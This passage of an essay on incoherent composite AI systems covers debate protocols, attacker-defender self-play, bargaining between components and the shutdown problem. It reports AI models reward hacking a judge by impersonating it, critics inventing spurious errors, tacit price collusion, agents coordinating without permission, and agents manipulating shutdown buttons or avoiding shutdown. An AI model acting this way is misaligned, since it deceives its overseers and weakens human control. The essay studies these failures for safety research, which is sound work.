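Each learner does well by its own standards throughout. Its *regret*, the average amount by which the best fixed strategy would have beaten its actual play, shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the time spent playing. The incoherence therefore does not come from a faulty component.

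Neural networks complicate this further because players adjust parameters that affect their strategies only indirectly. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study a class of such games in which a smooth function turns each player's parameters into a strategy. They find the same cycles in continuous time. With discrete steps, the players drift away from the equilibrium, as the pair with losses xy and −xy does. Learning can also get stuck because of how the parameters produce the strategies. The parameters then stop changing and the pair looks settled, even though the strategies are not an equilibrium of the underlying game.

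### Stable results from unstable learning

A zero-sum game has a definite *value* even while the players' strategies cycle. John von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem that one player can guarantee an average payoff of at least this value, and the other can stop it from getting more. In matching pennies the value is zero, since either player can secure it by tossing a coin. The maximal lottery for a voting cycle is the same kind of equilibrium strategy, and it stays fixed even if the learners searching for it keep changing their strategies.

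Average play can also converge when actual play does not. In matching pennies, a player who alternates between equally long stretches of heads and tails is never close to even odds at any one time, but is on average. In zero-sum games, average play under follow-the-regularized-leader approaches an equilibrium. Flokas and colleagues also recover the equilibrium by averaging play in some of their games.

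With discrete steps, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. Gidel and colleagues show that if two players with losses xy and −xy take turns updating, they stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium and their average position converges to it. If they update simultaneously, even their average position spirals outwards.

Another remedy, *extrapolation*, makes the players themselves settle. Both work out where their next step would take them, calculate the slopes of their losses at that point, and use those slopes to move from their current positions. For the same pair, this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴ at each step. With h at 0.1, the squared distance halves in about 70 steps, whereas ordinary simultaneous steps double it in about the same number. Gidel and colleagues tested averaging and extrapolation on GANs that generated small images and improved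 a standard quality score by 4 to 6%. Letcher and colleagues' correction, which uses the antisymmetric part of J to adjust each step, let a GAN learn a pattern of 16 clusters that it failed to learn with ordinary simultaneous steps.

Whether an adversarial pair is coherent therefore depends partly on which of its outputs people use. The latest strategies may cycle while the average strategy, or the value of the game, stays fixed.

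### Debaters and their judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a zero-sum game to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Each debater learns to maximize its own chance of winning.

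"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument that both debaters consider decisive, rather than a full list of arguments.

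Debate can shorten a long calculation in the same way. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers are below a billion and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then divides it in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play and a judge limited to quick calculations, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy and do not expect trained debaters to achieve it.

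Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth at every equilibrium and that training will be stable near one. Otherwise, they write, the debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against lies, and then lose to an opponent that starts lying again, in a cycle like those in matching pennies.

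The debaters' goals stay opposed even if training succeeds, so any coherence has to come from the judge's verdicts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies protocols in which the side with the correct answer has a strategy that gives it a high chance of winning whatever the opponent does. If one debate is about a claim and another is about its negation, the truthful side has the advantage in both, so the verdicts tend to be consistent. This requires the judge to favour the truth equally in both debates.

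Human judges do not always do so. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, across 369 judgments. If the side supporting a statement always spoke first, judges would accept a true claim 63% of the time. In a debate about the claim's negation, the truthful side would speak second, so judges would wrongly accept the negation 59% of the time. These acceptance rates add up to 122%, so if the averages hold for judges who rule on both statements, they would accept both at least 22% of the time. In the 72 debates without an attempt to bias the judge, judges were right 75% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, which would raise the sum to 143%.

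Holding every debate in both orders and averaging the verdicts would make the composite coherent. Judges would then accept the claim 52% of the time and its negation 48%, which add up to 100%. But the composite would be almost useless, because its verdicts would be right only 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

Speaking order may matter less to AI judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested judges that chose between two responses, without a debate. For the median language model from 2026, moving a response to second place changed its share of the verdicts by two percentage points or less. Other features had larger effects. Averaged over twelve tests for bias, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o. Adding more judges does not reliably remove bias. In a case study in *Judging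 with Many Minds* (2025), two referees and a "meta-judge" that assessed their judgments all gave inconsistent verdicts after the two answers swapped places.

### Experiments with AI debaters

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without training the debaters. A stronger model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the stronger model argued for its answer. In the debates, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. Because the critic could agree, both debaters could win, so the game was not zero-sum.

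The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect answers.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
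| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the criticism. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

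Training debaters to win is a harder test, because they can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. One prompt made it a generator that solved the problem, and another made it a critic of the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. If it favoured the generator six times, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always added up to 1 before penalties, so the single network playing both roles could not increase their total by playing better.

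Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the generator's solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth about as well as they had at the start, and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because on tasks without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

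Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycles. A steady win rate between the current generator and critic doesn't rule them out, because both could be changing their strategies while neither gets ahead. They therefore matched each version of the generator against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. In the circling example, each player's next step always improves its result against the opponent's current position. The generator and critic improved in this way early on, but not consistently after about 40% of training, and no clear cycles appeared. This is one experiment on one kind of task, and they had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable.

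They had to restrain the critic as well. Without a word limit, it won on almost every problem because its long responses persuaded the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default teach the players to exploit the judge. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge by winning with spurious objections.

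Whether Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution, it ended up objecting to nearly everything, because the reward was the same in both cases. Identifying a component's goal therefore requires looking at its training reward as well as its prompt.

How much debate helps depends largely on the judge. Results with weak AI judges may understate what debate can do for people, given the difference reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). However, Kenton and colleagues found that a very weak judge benefited from a longer debate. When they stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited it to fifty words, adding a rebuttal from the generator raised its accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with a single criticism.

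### Agreements that do not last

Researchers also use "debate" for a cooperative method in which several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. These models share the goal of being right, so there is less reason to expect cycles, but their agreements may not last. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three models answer 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange reasoning, one corrects its mistake and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. Stopping at the first majority would have given the wrong answer, 17.

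Ruan and colleagues paired a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, to test how readily models change their answers. After one exchange, the weak model changed 64 of its 100 answers on the knowledge test MMLU and 70 of 90 on AIME, a mathematics competition. The strong model changed 1 on MMLU and 10 on AIME. The weak model's accuracy rose from 43% to 79% on MMLU and from 3% to 54% on AIME. These changes look like movement towards better answers rather than cycling. Three models that were more evenly matched took an average of 2.0 to 4.1 rounds to converge, depending on the test.

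Tillmann notes that almost all such systems stop after a fixed number of rounds. This does no harm if the models have converged by then, but if they were cycling, the answer would depend on when they stopped, as it would if someone stopped the two penny players after three moves instead of four.

Ruan and colleagues instead accept an answer only when enough models have given it for several rounds in a row. Their system ran between 1.2 and 20 times faster than the alternatives they tested, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs. They also prove that later answers are never worse than earlier ones, but the proof assumes that a model which reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. This assumption fails in their own data, where the weak model read AIME solutions that were right 70% of the time and then answered only 54% correctly. Waiting for a lasting majority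 is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the majority is right.

### Attackers and defenders

In safety testing, a *red team* looks for inputs that make a system misbehave, and a *blue team* tries to prevent it. Developers can turn this into self-play by training one model to write attacks and another, or the same model in a second role, to resist them. The rewards are zero-sum, so any gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the defender.

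Suppose an attacker can hide a harmful request in a story or in a code, and the defender can guard against only one of these at a time. An attack always fails if the defender is guarding against it. Otherwise, a story succeeds 60% of the time and a code 30%. This is matching pennies with unequal stakes. If the attacker uses stories, the defender learns to guard against them, so the attacker switches to codes. The defender then learns to guard against codes, and the attacker returns to stories.

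When the defender has just caught up, it blocks all the latest attacks but can still be vulnerable to earlier ones. If it has just switched to codes, for example, an attacker who went back to stories would succeed 60% of the time. Testing the defender only against the current attacker therefore makes it look safer than it is. Testing it against earlier attackers as well would reveal this weakness. Kenton and colleagues made a similar comparison between different versions of the generator and critic.

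The value of this game is a 20% success rate for the attacker. The defender can hold the attacker to that rate by choosing its guard at random, against stories two thirds of the time and against codes one third. A defender that can guard against both at once is better. The game then has an equilibrium in which the defender always does so, which removes the reason for cycling. Whether self-play falls into a cycle may therefore depend on whether the defender can remember its old defences while it learns new ones. A defender could also achieve perfect safety by refusing every request, so developers need to reward helpfulness too. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and the attacker and defender may find ways to cooperate.

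Kenton and colleagues' critic is an attacker in this sense, because it is rewarded for undermining the generator's solution. Their preliminary tests support training both sides together, since critics that did not learn during training gave results no better than having no critic. A generator can adapt to a fixed critic's weaknesses, as the attacker in the example adapts to a fixed guard.

In another version, the generator began as the saboteur, with a prompt to give wrong answers. At first it did so, sometimes mentioning the instruction in its solution. As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a normally prompted generator. This happened with and without a critic, so the rewards were enough to override the prompt. The critic again helped by keeping the judge reliable afterwards.

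With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also prompted the critic to steer the judge to the wrong verdict. After training, the critic still invented errors and the judge still believed it, although the generator's accuracy improved. So one component can do what the designer wants while its opponent does not. Kenton and colleagues describe the prompts as a mild test, and leave open whether debate would also overcome misleading behaviour a model had learned in earlier training.

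## Whether the components will bargain the incoherence away

Players in a zero-sum game have nothing to bargain over, because one wins exactly what the other loses. The pizza committee is different. Its vetoes can leave both John and David worse off than they need to be, which gives them a reason to make a deal. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell argue that capable components will do so. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues the same about traders in a market. Their argument has three premises:

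1. Preference gaps cost every component something.
2. A contract between the components could recover what they lose.
3. Capable components will find such a contract and keep to it.

If all three are true, a composite of capable components should end up choosing like a utility maximizer. For example, Alice and Bob could accept both trades they refused one at a time and share the gain, so that each ends up with more peppers. Soares grants that many existing systems pass up gains like this, and makes the prediction only for capable components.

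### A contract for the pizza committee

In the earlier case, the committee is equally likely to have mushroom, with an offer of anchovy, or anchovy, with an offer of pepperoni. With the vetoes, David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both men promise not to veto, the averages rise to 2.5 and 2.

The contract doesn't require them to agree about anchovy. They still get anchovy half the time. The other half, they get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni.

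The same contract fails if the committee starts with anchovy three-quarters of the time. David would then concede three times as often as John, and his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. But they can roll a die and hold David to his promise only on a one or a two. David's average then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. The committee again ends up with anchovy as often as it did without a contract, and pepperoni replaces mushroom the rest of the time. A similar adjustment works for any starting odds, as long as both starting toppings are possible.

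One third is not the only probability that works. If David's promise binds with probability q, the averages are

David: 3 − 0.75q

John: 1 + 1.5q

Both men gain whenever q is between 1/6 and 2/3, but David wants it as low as possible and John as high as possible. Their gains are equal at q = 1/3, but doubling all of David's utilities would move that point without changing his preferences. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, is q = 5/12 on any scale. This is one of several ideas of fairness, and Soares accepts that components need some shared idea of fairness as well as their utilities.

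Once the committee uses the die, its preferences no longer have gaps, and a utility function can explain its choices. If we give David's utilities a weight of two thirds and John's a weight of one third, mushroom scores 4/3, and anchovy and pepperoni both score 7/3. A maximizer of this sum would always trade mushroom for anchovy and would accept a die roll between anchovy and pepperoni.

Some gaps do no harm, however, so the first premise is not always true. If the shop stopped selling pepperoni, John would get nothing in return for accepting anchovy, and no contract about vetoes could help both men. David would have to compensate him in some other way.

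### What can prevent a deal

The die contract assumes that John and David agree about how often each situation arises. Suppose David thinks the committee will start with anchovy 90% of the time, and John thinks 60%. David expects to concede often and get little in return, so he accepts only if q is below about 0.22. John accepts only if q is above 0.33, so no version of the contract suits them both. A side bet on the starting pizza could help by paying each man in the situation where he expects to concede.

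Even if components with different beliefs reach a deal, the resulting system may not be an ordinary utility maximizer. In Critch and Russell's analysis, the best joint plan shifts weight towards whichever component predicts better. A joint plan for components that differ in patience also needs weights that change over time.

The parties may lose more by negotiating than they gain from the contract. In the three-in-four case, if making the contract lowers each man's payoff by more than 0.25, no value of q leaves both better off. A committee that reuses one contract for a thousand offers can spread that loss across them, so deals are more likely where the same conflict recurs.

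Private information is harder to overcome, because each side can gain by exaggerating how much it would lose by conceding. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even perfectly rational bargainers can miss deals for this reason. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item, and either could turn out to value it more. No voluntary procedure can then guarantee that they trade whenever both would benefit, unless it receives an outside subsidy. Greater intelligence alone does not remove this obstacle, but AI components might avoid it if they could inspect each other's goals directly.

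A contract also has to be enforceable. When David has an anchovy pizza, worth 3 to him, keeping his promise means accepting a pepperoni pizza worth 2. He will prefer to break the promise if nobody can enforce it.

If the situation repeats, the men can have reason to keep their promises without enforcement. Suppose the committee faces the original fifty-fifty situation every day, and John will never concede again if David breaks his promise. By breaking it, David gains 1 today but loses an average of 0.5 on every later day. Keeping his word is better for him if he values each day at least two thirds as much as the day before, and the same threshold applies to John. With the die contract, the daily gain from cooperating is only 0.25, so the threshold rises to 0.8. Both men must also be able to see the die, or David could claim that it came up four.

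### Planning ahead without closing the gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the argument depends on a short-sighted veto rule, in which each member compares an offer only with what the committee has now. A chooser with incomplete preferences could follow a different rule. Wentworth discusses Thornley's objection in the comments on his essay *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*.

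*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) summarizes a rule that Thornley proposed in 2023, which is never to accept an offer that is worse than something you have already turned down. Suppose a chooser with the committee's preferences follows this rule and is willing to swap across gaps. It swaps pepperoni for anchovy, and a trader then offers it mushroom. The chooser has a gap between anchovy and mushroom, but it refuses because mushroom is worse than the pepperoni it gave up. It can therefore swap across gaps without ending up worse off than it started.

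Under this rule, a chooser may treat the same offer differently depending on what it had before, which some philosophers consider irrational. Thornley replies in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that for people who build AI systems, the question is whether a system can make a plan and stick to it, and it clearly can.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops a rule for choosers that look ahead. At each point, the chooser lists the plans still open to it. It discards any plan that is worse than another, along with any that it ranks equal to a discarded plan. If any of the remaining plans were acceptable earlier, it also discards those that were not. It may follow any plan that is left.

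Petersen proves that such a chooser avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains. The chooser loses options as it moves forward, but this cannot make an unbeaten plan beaten, so the plan it first chose stays acceptable. Because that plan is still on the list, the last step of the rule removes every plan that was unacceptable at the start. The chooser can therefore only end with an outcome that was unbeaten from the beginning. Under suitable assumptions, the result extends to uncertain situations, where a plan specifies what to do in each contingency.

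In the fifty-fifty case, the committee has four plans. The last column gives the weights on David's utility for which each plan maximizes the weighted sum of the two men's utilities. The two weights add up to 1.

| Swaps the committee accepts | David | John | Weight on David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1.5 | None |
| Mushroom for anchovy only | 3 | 1 | 2/3 or more |
| Both | 2.5 | 2 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
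| Anchovy for pepperoni only | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1/3 or less |

Petersen's rule excludes only the first of the four plans, because accepting both swaps is better for both men. The committee can therefore stop missing gains without deciding how to rank anchovy against the other two. It still needs an agreement, since each remaining plan includes a swap that one member would veto. Petersen's result therefore challenges the claim that a deal must give the components a complete ranking more than it challenges the claim that they will make a deal.

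Wentworth replies that the rule just completes the preferences all at once, when the chooser picks its plan. The table partly supports him, because each of the three remaining plans is one that some utility maximizer would choose. Petersen distinguishes what a rule requires from what a chooser happens to do. If a mule cannot rank hay against water and sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water.

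Wentworth's point becomes stronger over a longer series of choices. Suppose the committee faces the fifty-fifty case on Monday and again on Tuesday. If it accepts only anchovy on Monday and only pepperoni on Tuesday, David averages 2.25 and John 1.75. Accepting both swaps on both days would give them 2.5 and 2. A committee that plans for both days must rule out anchovy only followed by pepperoni only, even though each is acceptable alone. All three plans are still open on Monday, but Monday's choice limits what the committee may do on Tuesday. If John and David have the same beliefs and patience and can use a die, every plan that misses no gain maximizes a weighted sum with the same weights throughout. These conditions don't determine which weights to start with.

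Thornley concedes much of this in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). Agents that follow such rules act as if they were gradually closing their gaps, and with enough variety in their choices they would eventually behave like agents with complete preferences. Petersen is more optimistic and proves a limit on how far the gaps can close when unforeseen options appear. Suppose the options fall into separate classes, with no gaps inside a class and no preferences between classes. Then at least as many options as there are classes will always remain open, however many choices the agent faces. The pizza committee's options cannot be divided this way, because anchovy and pepperoni have a gap between them but both rank below sausage.

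### Why gaps matter for shutdown

One proposal for keeping AI systems under human control depends on preference gaps. The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent or cause the request, but otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Complete preferences make it difficult to keep an agent neutral about when it is shut down. Suppose an agent prefers a long run in which it earns $2 to an equally long run in which it earns $1. If it is indifferent between the $1 run and some shorter run, it must prefer the $2 run to the shorter one, which gives it a reason to avoid early shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to have a preference gap between every two runs of different lengths, but still to have preferences between runs of the same length.

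Thornley gives the example of an agent that wants only to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of making one paperclip before an early shutdown and a 10% chance of making three before a later one. If it resists, it has a 10% chance of making none before the early shutdown and a 90% chance of making two before the later one. An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. An agent with Thornley's gaps compares only runs of equal length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so it does not resist.

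A version of the pizza contract could undermine this. Anchovy now stands for any outcome in which someone presses the shutdown button, and mushroom and pepperoni stand for a worse and a better outcome in which nobody does. Wentworth points out that a single agent could commit itself to causing the press in some cases and preventing it in as many others. In one commenter's example, the chance of a press stays at 50%, but the chance of the better unpressed outcome rises from 10% to 40% and that of the worse one falls from 40% to 10%. The agent gets better results and is shut down just as often, but it now controls when the button is pressed, a decision the button was meant to leave to people.

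Thornley's main answer is that interfering with the button uses time, energy or computing power. The agent would do better in runs of every length if it spent those resources on its goal instead, so it already prefers not to interfere. Closing a gap in its preferences does not reverse a preference it already has. In the commenter's example, using those resources would make the pressed outcomes slightly worse, so the trade would no longer be a clear improvement.

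Several doubts in the discussion concern what an agent gives up by interfering. An agent might have idle time in which it could interfere without giving anything up. Lying to its operators might take less effort than gathering true information, and a button that needs maintenance might fail if the agent does nothing. The same commenter doubts that training could produce gaps firm enough to resist very lopsided trades. A person who seems unable to rank two options would probably still accept an even chance of gaining a billion dollars with one or losing a dollar with the other.

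A small loss is more likely to deter a single agent from closing the gaps in its preferences than to deter a committee. Suppose the die contract made every anchovy pizza worth 0.1 less to both men. The committee ends up with anchovy three quarters of the time, so each man would lose 0.075 on average, but he would still sign because the contract otherwise gains him 0.25. John and David can weigh a small loss on one pizza against a larger gain on another because each has a complete ranking. An agent that cannot compare pressed with unpressed outcomes cannot do this. The contract argument is therefore stronger for composites made of utility maximizers than for single agents trained to have gaps.

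The two kinds of gap also lead to different behaviour. The pizza committee keeps what it has when its members disagree, whereas Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random. Wentworth's test is whether the agent will give anything up to exchange one option for the other. Thornley's proposal therefore also assumes that an agent trained to choose at random between two outcomes will refuse to give anything up to make one of them more likely.

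Gaps can also make an agent less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds while staying neutral about how long each game lasted. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly, but the measure of usefulness compared them only with the best result for a game of the same length. Thorstad points out that this measure misses what the agents lose by being neutral about length. If pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the long game offers ten coins and the short one offers one, this agent averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets ten. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more. Even if an agent never closes its own gaps, developers who want better performance may train them away.

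Other agents could also exploit the gaps. Thornley lists this as an open problem, because another agent might have to give up very little to get one of these agents to do something undesirable.

### Do AI agents make such deals?

Competing sellers face much the same problem as John and David. Each could gain today by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers, and the models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. This is *tacit collusion*, in which rivals restrain themselves without an explicit agreement. As with the repeated pizza offers, it can last because a seller that expects undercutting to start a price war has a reason not to undercut.

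In August 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted together. This is evidence that agents can coordinate without their designers intending it, but cooperation is easier for agents that want the same thing. The contract argument requires components to make concessions to others with different goals, and the pricing experiment is closer to that situation.

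Other results suggest that language models often leave gains unclaimed. Struski and colleagues, for example, observed inefficient markets. Kotawala's forecasting specialists also stayed incoherent even when they saw one another's answers, although they had no conflicting goals and only needed to make their numbers fit together.

A deal between components can also harm the people the composite is supposed to serve. When sellers agree to keep prices high, buyers pay more. In a coding system, a security checker might let a risky change through if the tester approves a change the checker wants. Both components would gain by their own standards, but the user would lose the protection their vetoes were meant to provide.

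Researchers could test the argument by giving two models John's and David's rankings, a veto each and a long series of offers. They could vary whether the models can talk, whether their promises are binding and how often the committee starts with anchovy. If the argument is right, more capable models should concede more often, especially when they expect many more offers. In the three-in-four case, if John always accepts anchovy, David should accept pepperoni between one sixth and two thirds of the time. Outside that range, one of them would be better off with the vetoes.

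## Whether an incoherent composite is still an agent, and a safer one

Developers might have reason to welcome any incoherence that the components do not remove by bargaining. Many worries about advanced AI concern a system that has learned the wrong goal and pursues it consistently, perhaps by seeking power or by deceiving its developers so that they do not change the goal. Xu and Rivera describe goal-directed behaviour as a prerequisite for this kind of failure. If so, a composite whose choices fit no single goal would seem not to be an agent in the worrying sense, and would therefore seem safer than a single agent with the same abilities.

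A composite may lack a single goal and still count as an agent, and a system that is not an agent may still be dangerous.

### The case for competing parts

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defends building advanced AI out of many services instead of one general agent. Each service has a bounded task, such as translating a text, and together they could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could. Drexler sees no reason to expect a set of services to become one utility maximizer, since there is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities, and rational agents can fail to reach outcomes that would benefit them all.

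On this view, conflict between services helps the client. Two services can compete for the same job, and one can criticize what another proposes. A client who doubts one service can consult its rival, which is impossible with a single agent. Another service could predict which outcomes people would approve of, and developers could use its predictions to check the rest of the system.

Drexler also answers the argument that components will strike deals by arguing that a fixed function, such as a translator that always gives the same output for the same input, cannot negotiate or adjust its behaviour to suit another agent. This answer is weaker for language models, because a model with fixed weights can still read another model's message and go along with its proposal. Some AI agents have already coordinated without permission.

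Much of the safety in this design comes from the limits on each task, not from incoherence. Drexler points out that a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, and that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. The translator has these limits even if it is a single, coherent system. Drexler also does not promise that a set of services will be safe. Developers could combine services into a unified agent, or evolutionary pressures could produce one that nobody intended. He also expects unwanted interactions between services to be routine.

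### Three agents or one

The committee that cycled through plans shows that the verdict can depend on where an observer draws the boundary. The trader offers the committee C when it has A, B when it has C, and A when it has B. Together, the models accept every offer, although each model alone would accept offers only until it had its favourite plan.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* test counts a system as an agent if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Each model passes, since someone who knows its ranking can predict all its votes. We can't predict the committee's choices from a favourite plan, because it gives up every plan it gets. The members' rankings and the voting rule explain those choices better than saying that the committee likes swapping for its own sake.

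We can quantify this comparison with Xu and Rivera's measure of goal-directedness. With three offers to accept or refuse, there are eight possible policies, so a random choice produces any particular one with probability 1/8. If we instead draw a random value for each plan, the best policy for a very patient chooser is to move to the most valuable plan and stay there. Each model's policy is best one third of the time, so its score is 1/3 divided by 1/8, or about 2.7. The committee's policy is never best, so its score is 0.

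The measure also allows rewards for moves instead of plans. Suppose the rewards for keeping each plan and for making each swap are random numbers between 0 and 1. Endless swapping is best if the average reward for the three swaps is higher than the reward for keeping any plan, which happens with probability 1/6. The committee then scores 1.3 and each model 2.2. A score above 1 means that a policy looks more goal-directed than a random one, so the committee now narrowly passes. Whether it passes therefore depends on what the observer lists as an outcome.

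Xu and Rivera tested single policies and single models, not composites. Their most informative clue was that goal-directed policies stay in one state less often than other policies do. This committee never stays in one state, so the clue could mislead an observer into judging it goal-directed.

An observer also has to decide which parts belong together. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, found no accepted formal method for doing this in the systems the thesis studied, although attributing goals to something seems to require such a method. Biehl proposes counting a pattern as one entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles also pass this test, so passing it could show at most that a committee is one entity, not that it is an agent.

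### What makes a group an agent

Philosophers who accept that groups can be agents allow for disagreement among the members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that an agent needs representations of how things are and how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. List argues that firms and states qualify because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour without treating them as agents. The pedestrians on a street do not qualify. A firm whose managers fight over strategy can still pursue profit consistently, so conflict between components does not show that the composite is incoherent.

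A group agent needs a procedure that keeps its attitudes consistent. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out List and Pettit's standards. The group's attitudes must fit together, its beliefs must usually be true, and members must be able to act on its behalf. A committee that accepts p and accepts q but rejects "p and q" fails the first standard. Porello concludes that, under ordinary logic, we cannot treat such a committee as an agent.

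A different procedure can turn the same three models into a group agent. One option is to require a larger majority. With k statements, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k rules out contradictions, but for three models and three statements that means unanimity, and the committee would often have no view. List and Pettit prefer procedures such as voting on the premises, which let a group hold a view that most of its members reject. For them, this independence is a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right.

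Moen disagrees, because members who care about the outcome can vote insincerely, like the code reviewer that could block a change by falsely voting no on a premise. The group's view then follows its members' preferences, so Moen concludes that we should explain its behaviour by looking at the individuals. The group may be dangerous whether or not it is an agent, because of either its own goals or those of whichever members control it.

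### Goals that every component shares

Suppose that each of the three plans would go better with more computing power. Every model then prefers each plan with extra computing power to the same plan without it. By the Pareto condition, so does the committee, whether it uses majority voting or vetoes. Now add shutdown as an option, which every model ranks last because it would end all three plans. Under majority voting, the committee would choose any plan over shutdown. Someone who tests the committee only on A, B and C will find no stable goal, even though it consistently seeks computing power and avoids shutdown. Those choices matter more for human control than its choices among the three plans.

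Researchers call aims like these *convergent instrumental goals* because they help with many different final goals. Components with very different tasks may therefore share them, and an aggregation rule that respects unanimity will not filter them out.

Drexler replies that tasks of limited scope and duration do not produce such goals. A translator has no use for extra power once it has finished the text. If this is true of every component, they share no such goal for the composite to inherit. But the protection again comes from each component's goals, so developers have to check those goals and cannot rely on disagreement among the components.

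Each model might also want computing power only for itself. If the three vote by majority on how to divide a fixed amount, they never settle, because two can always outvote the third and split what it has. But all three would vote for a larger total if each kept the same percentage.

Incoherence can also make a composite waste what it gains. The cycling committee would spend its extra resources on the trader's fees, leaving less for resisting shutdown. This protection lasts only while someone keeps offering swaps, and the same waste makes the committee equally bad at the work its owners want done.

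A rule that violates unanimity could remove a shared objection as well as a shared goal. Moen describes an example from Pettit with three premises. In a code review by three models, the premises might be that a change fixes the bug, breaks nothing else and is secure. Each model thinks a different premise is false, so all three would reject the change. But each premise wins by two votes to one, so a committee that votes on the premises would accept the change.

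### One component's goal

A single component can pursue its goal through the composite, and incoherence can make this easier. When majority preferences cycle, whoever sets the order of votes in a knockout can choose the winner. If model 1 sets the order, the committee picks plan A every time and looks from outside like an agent that wants A.

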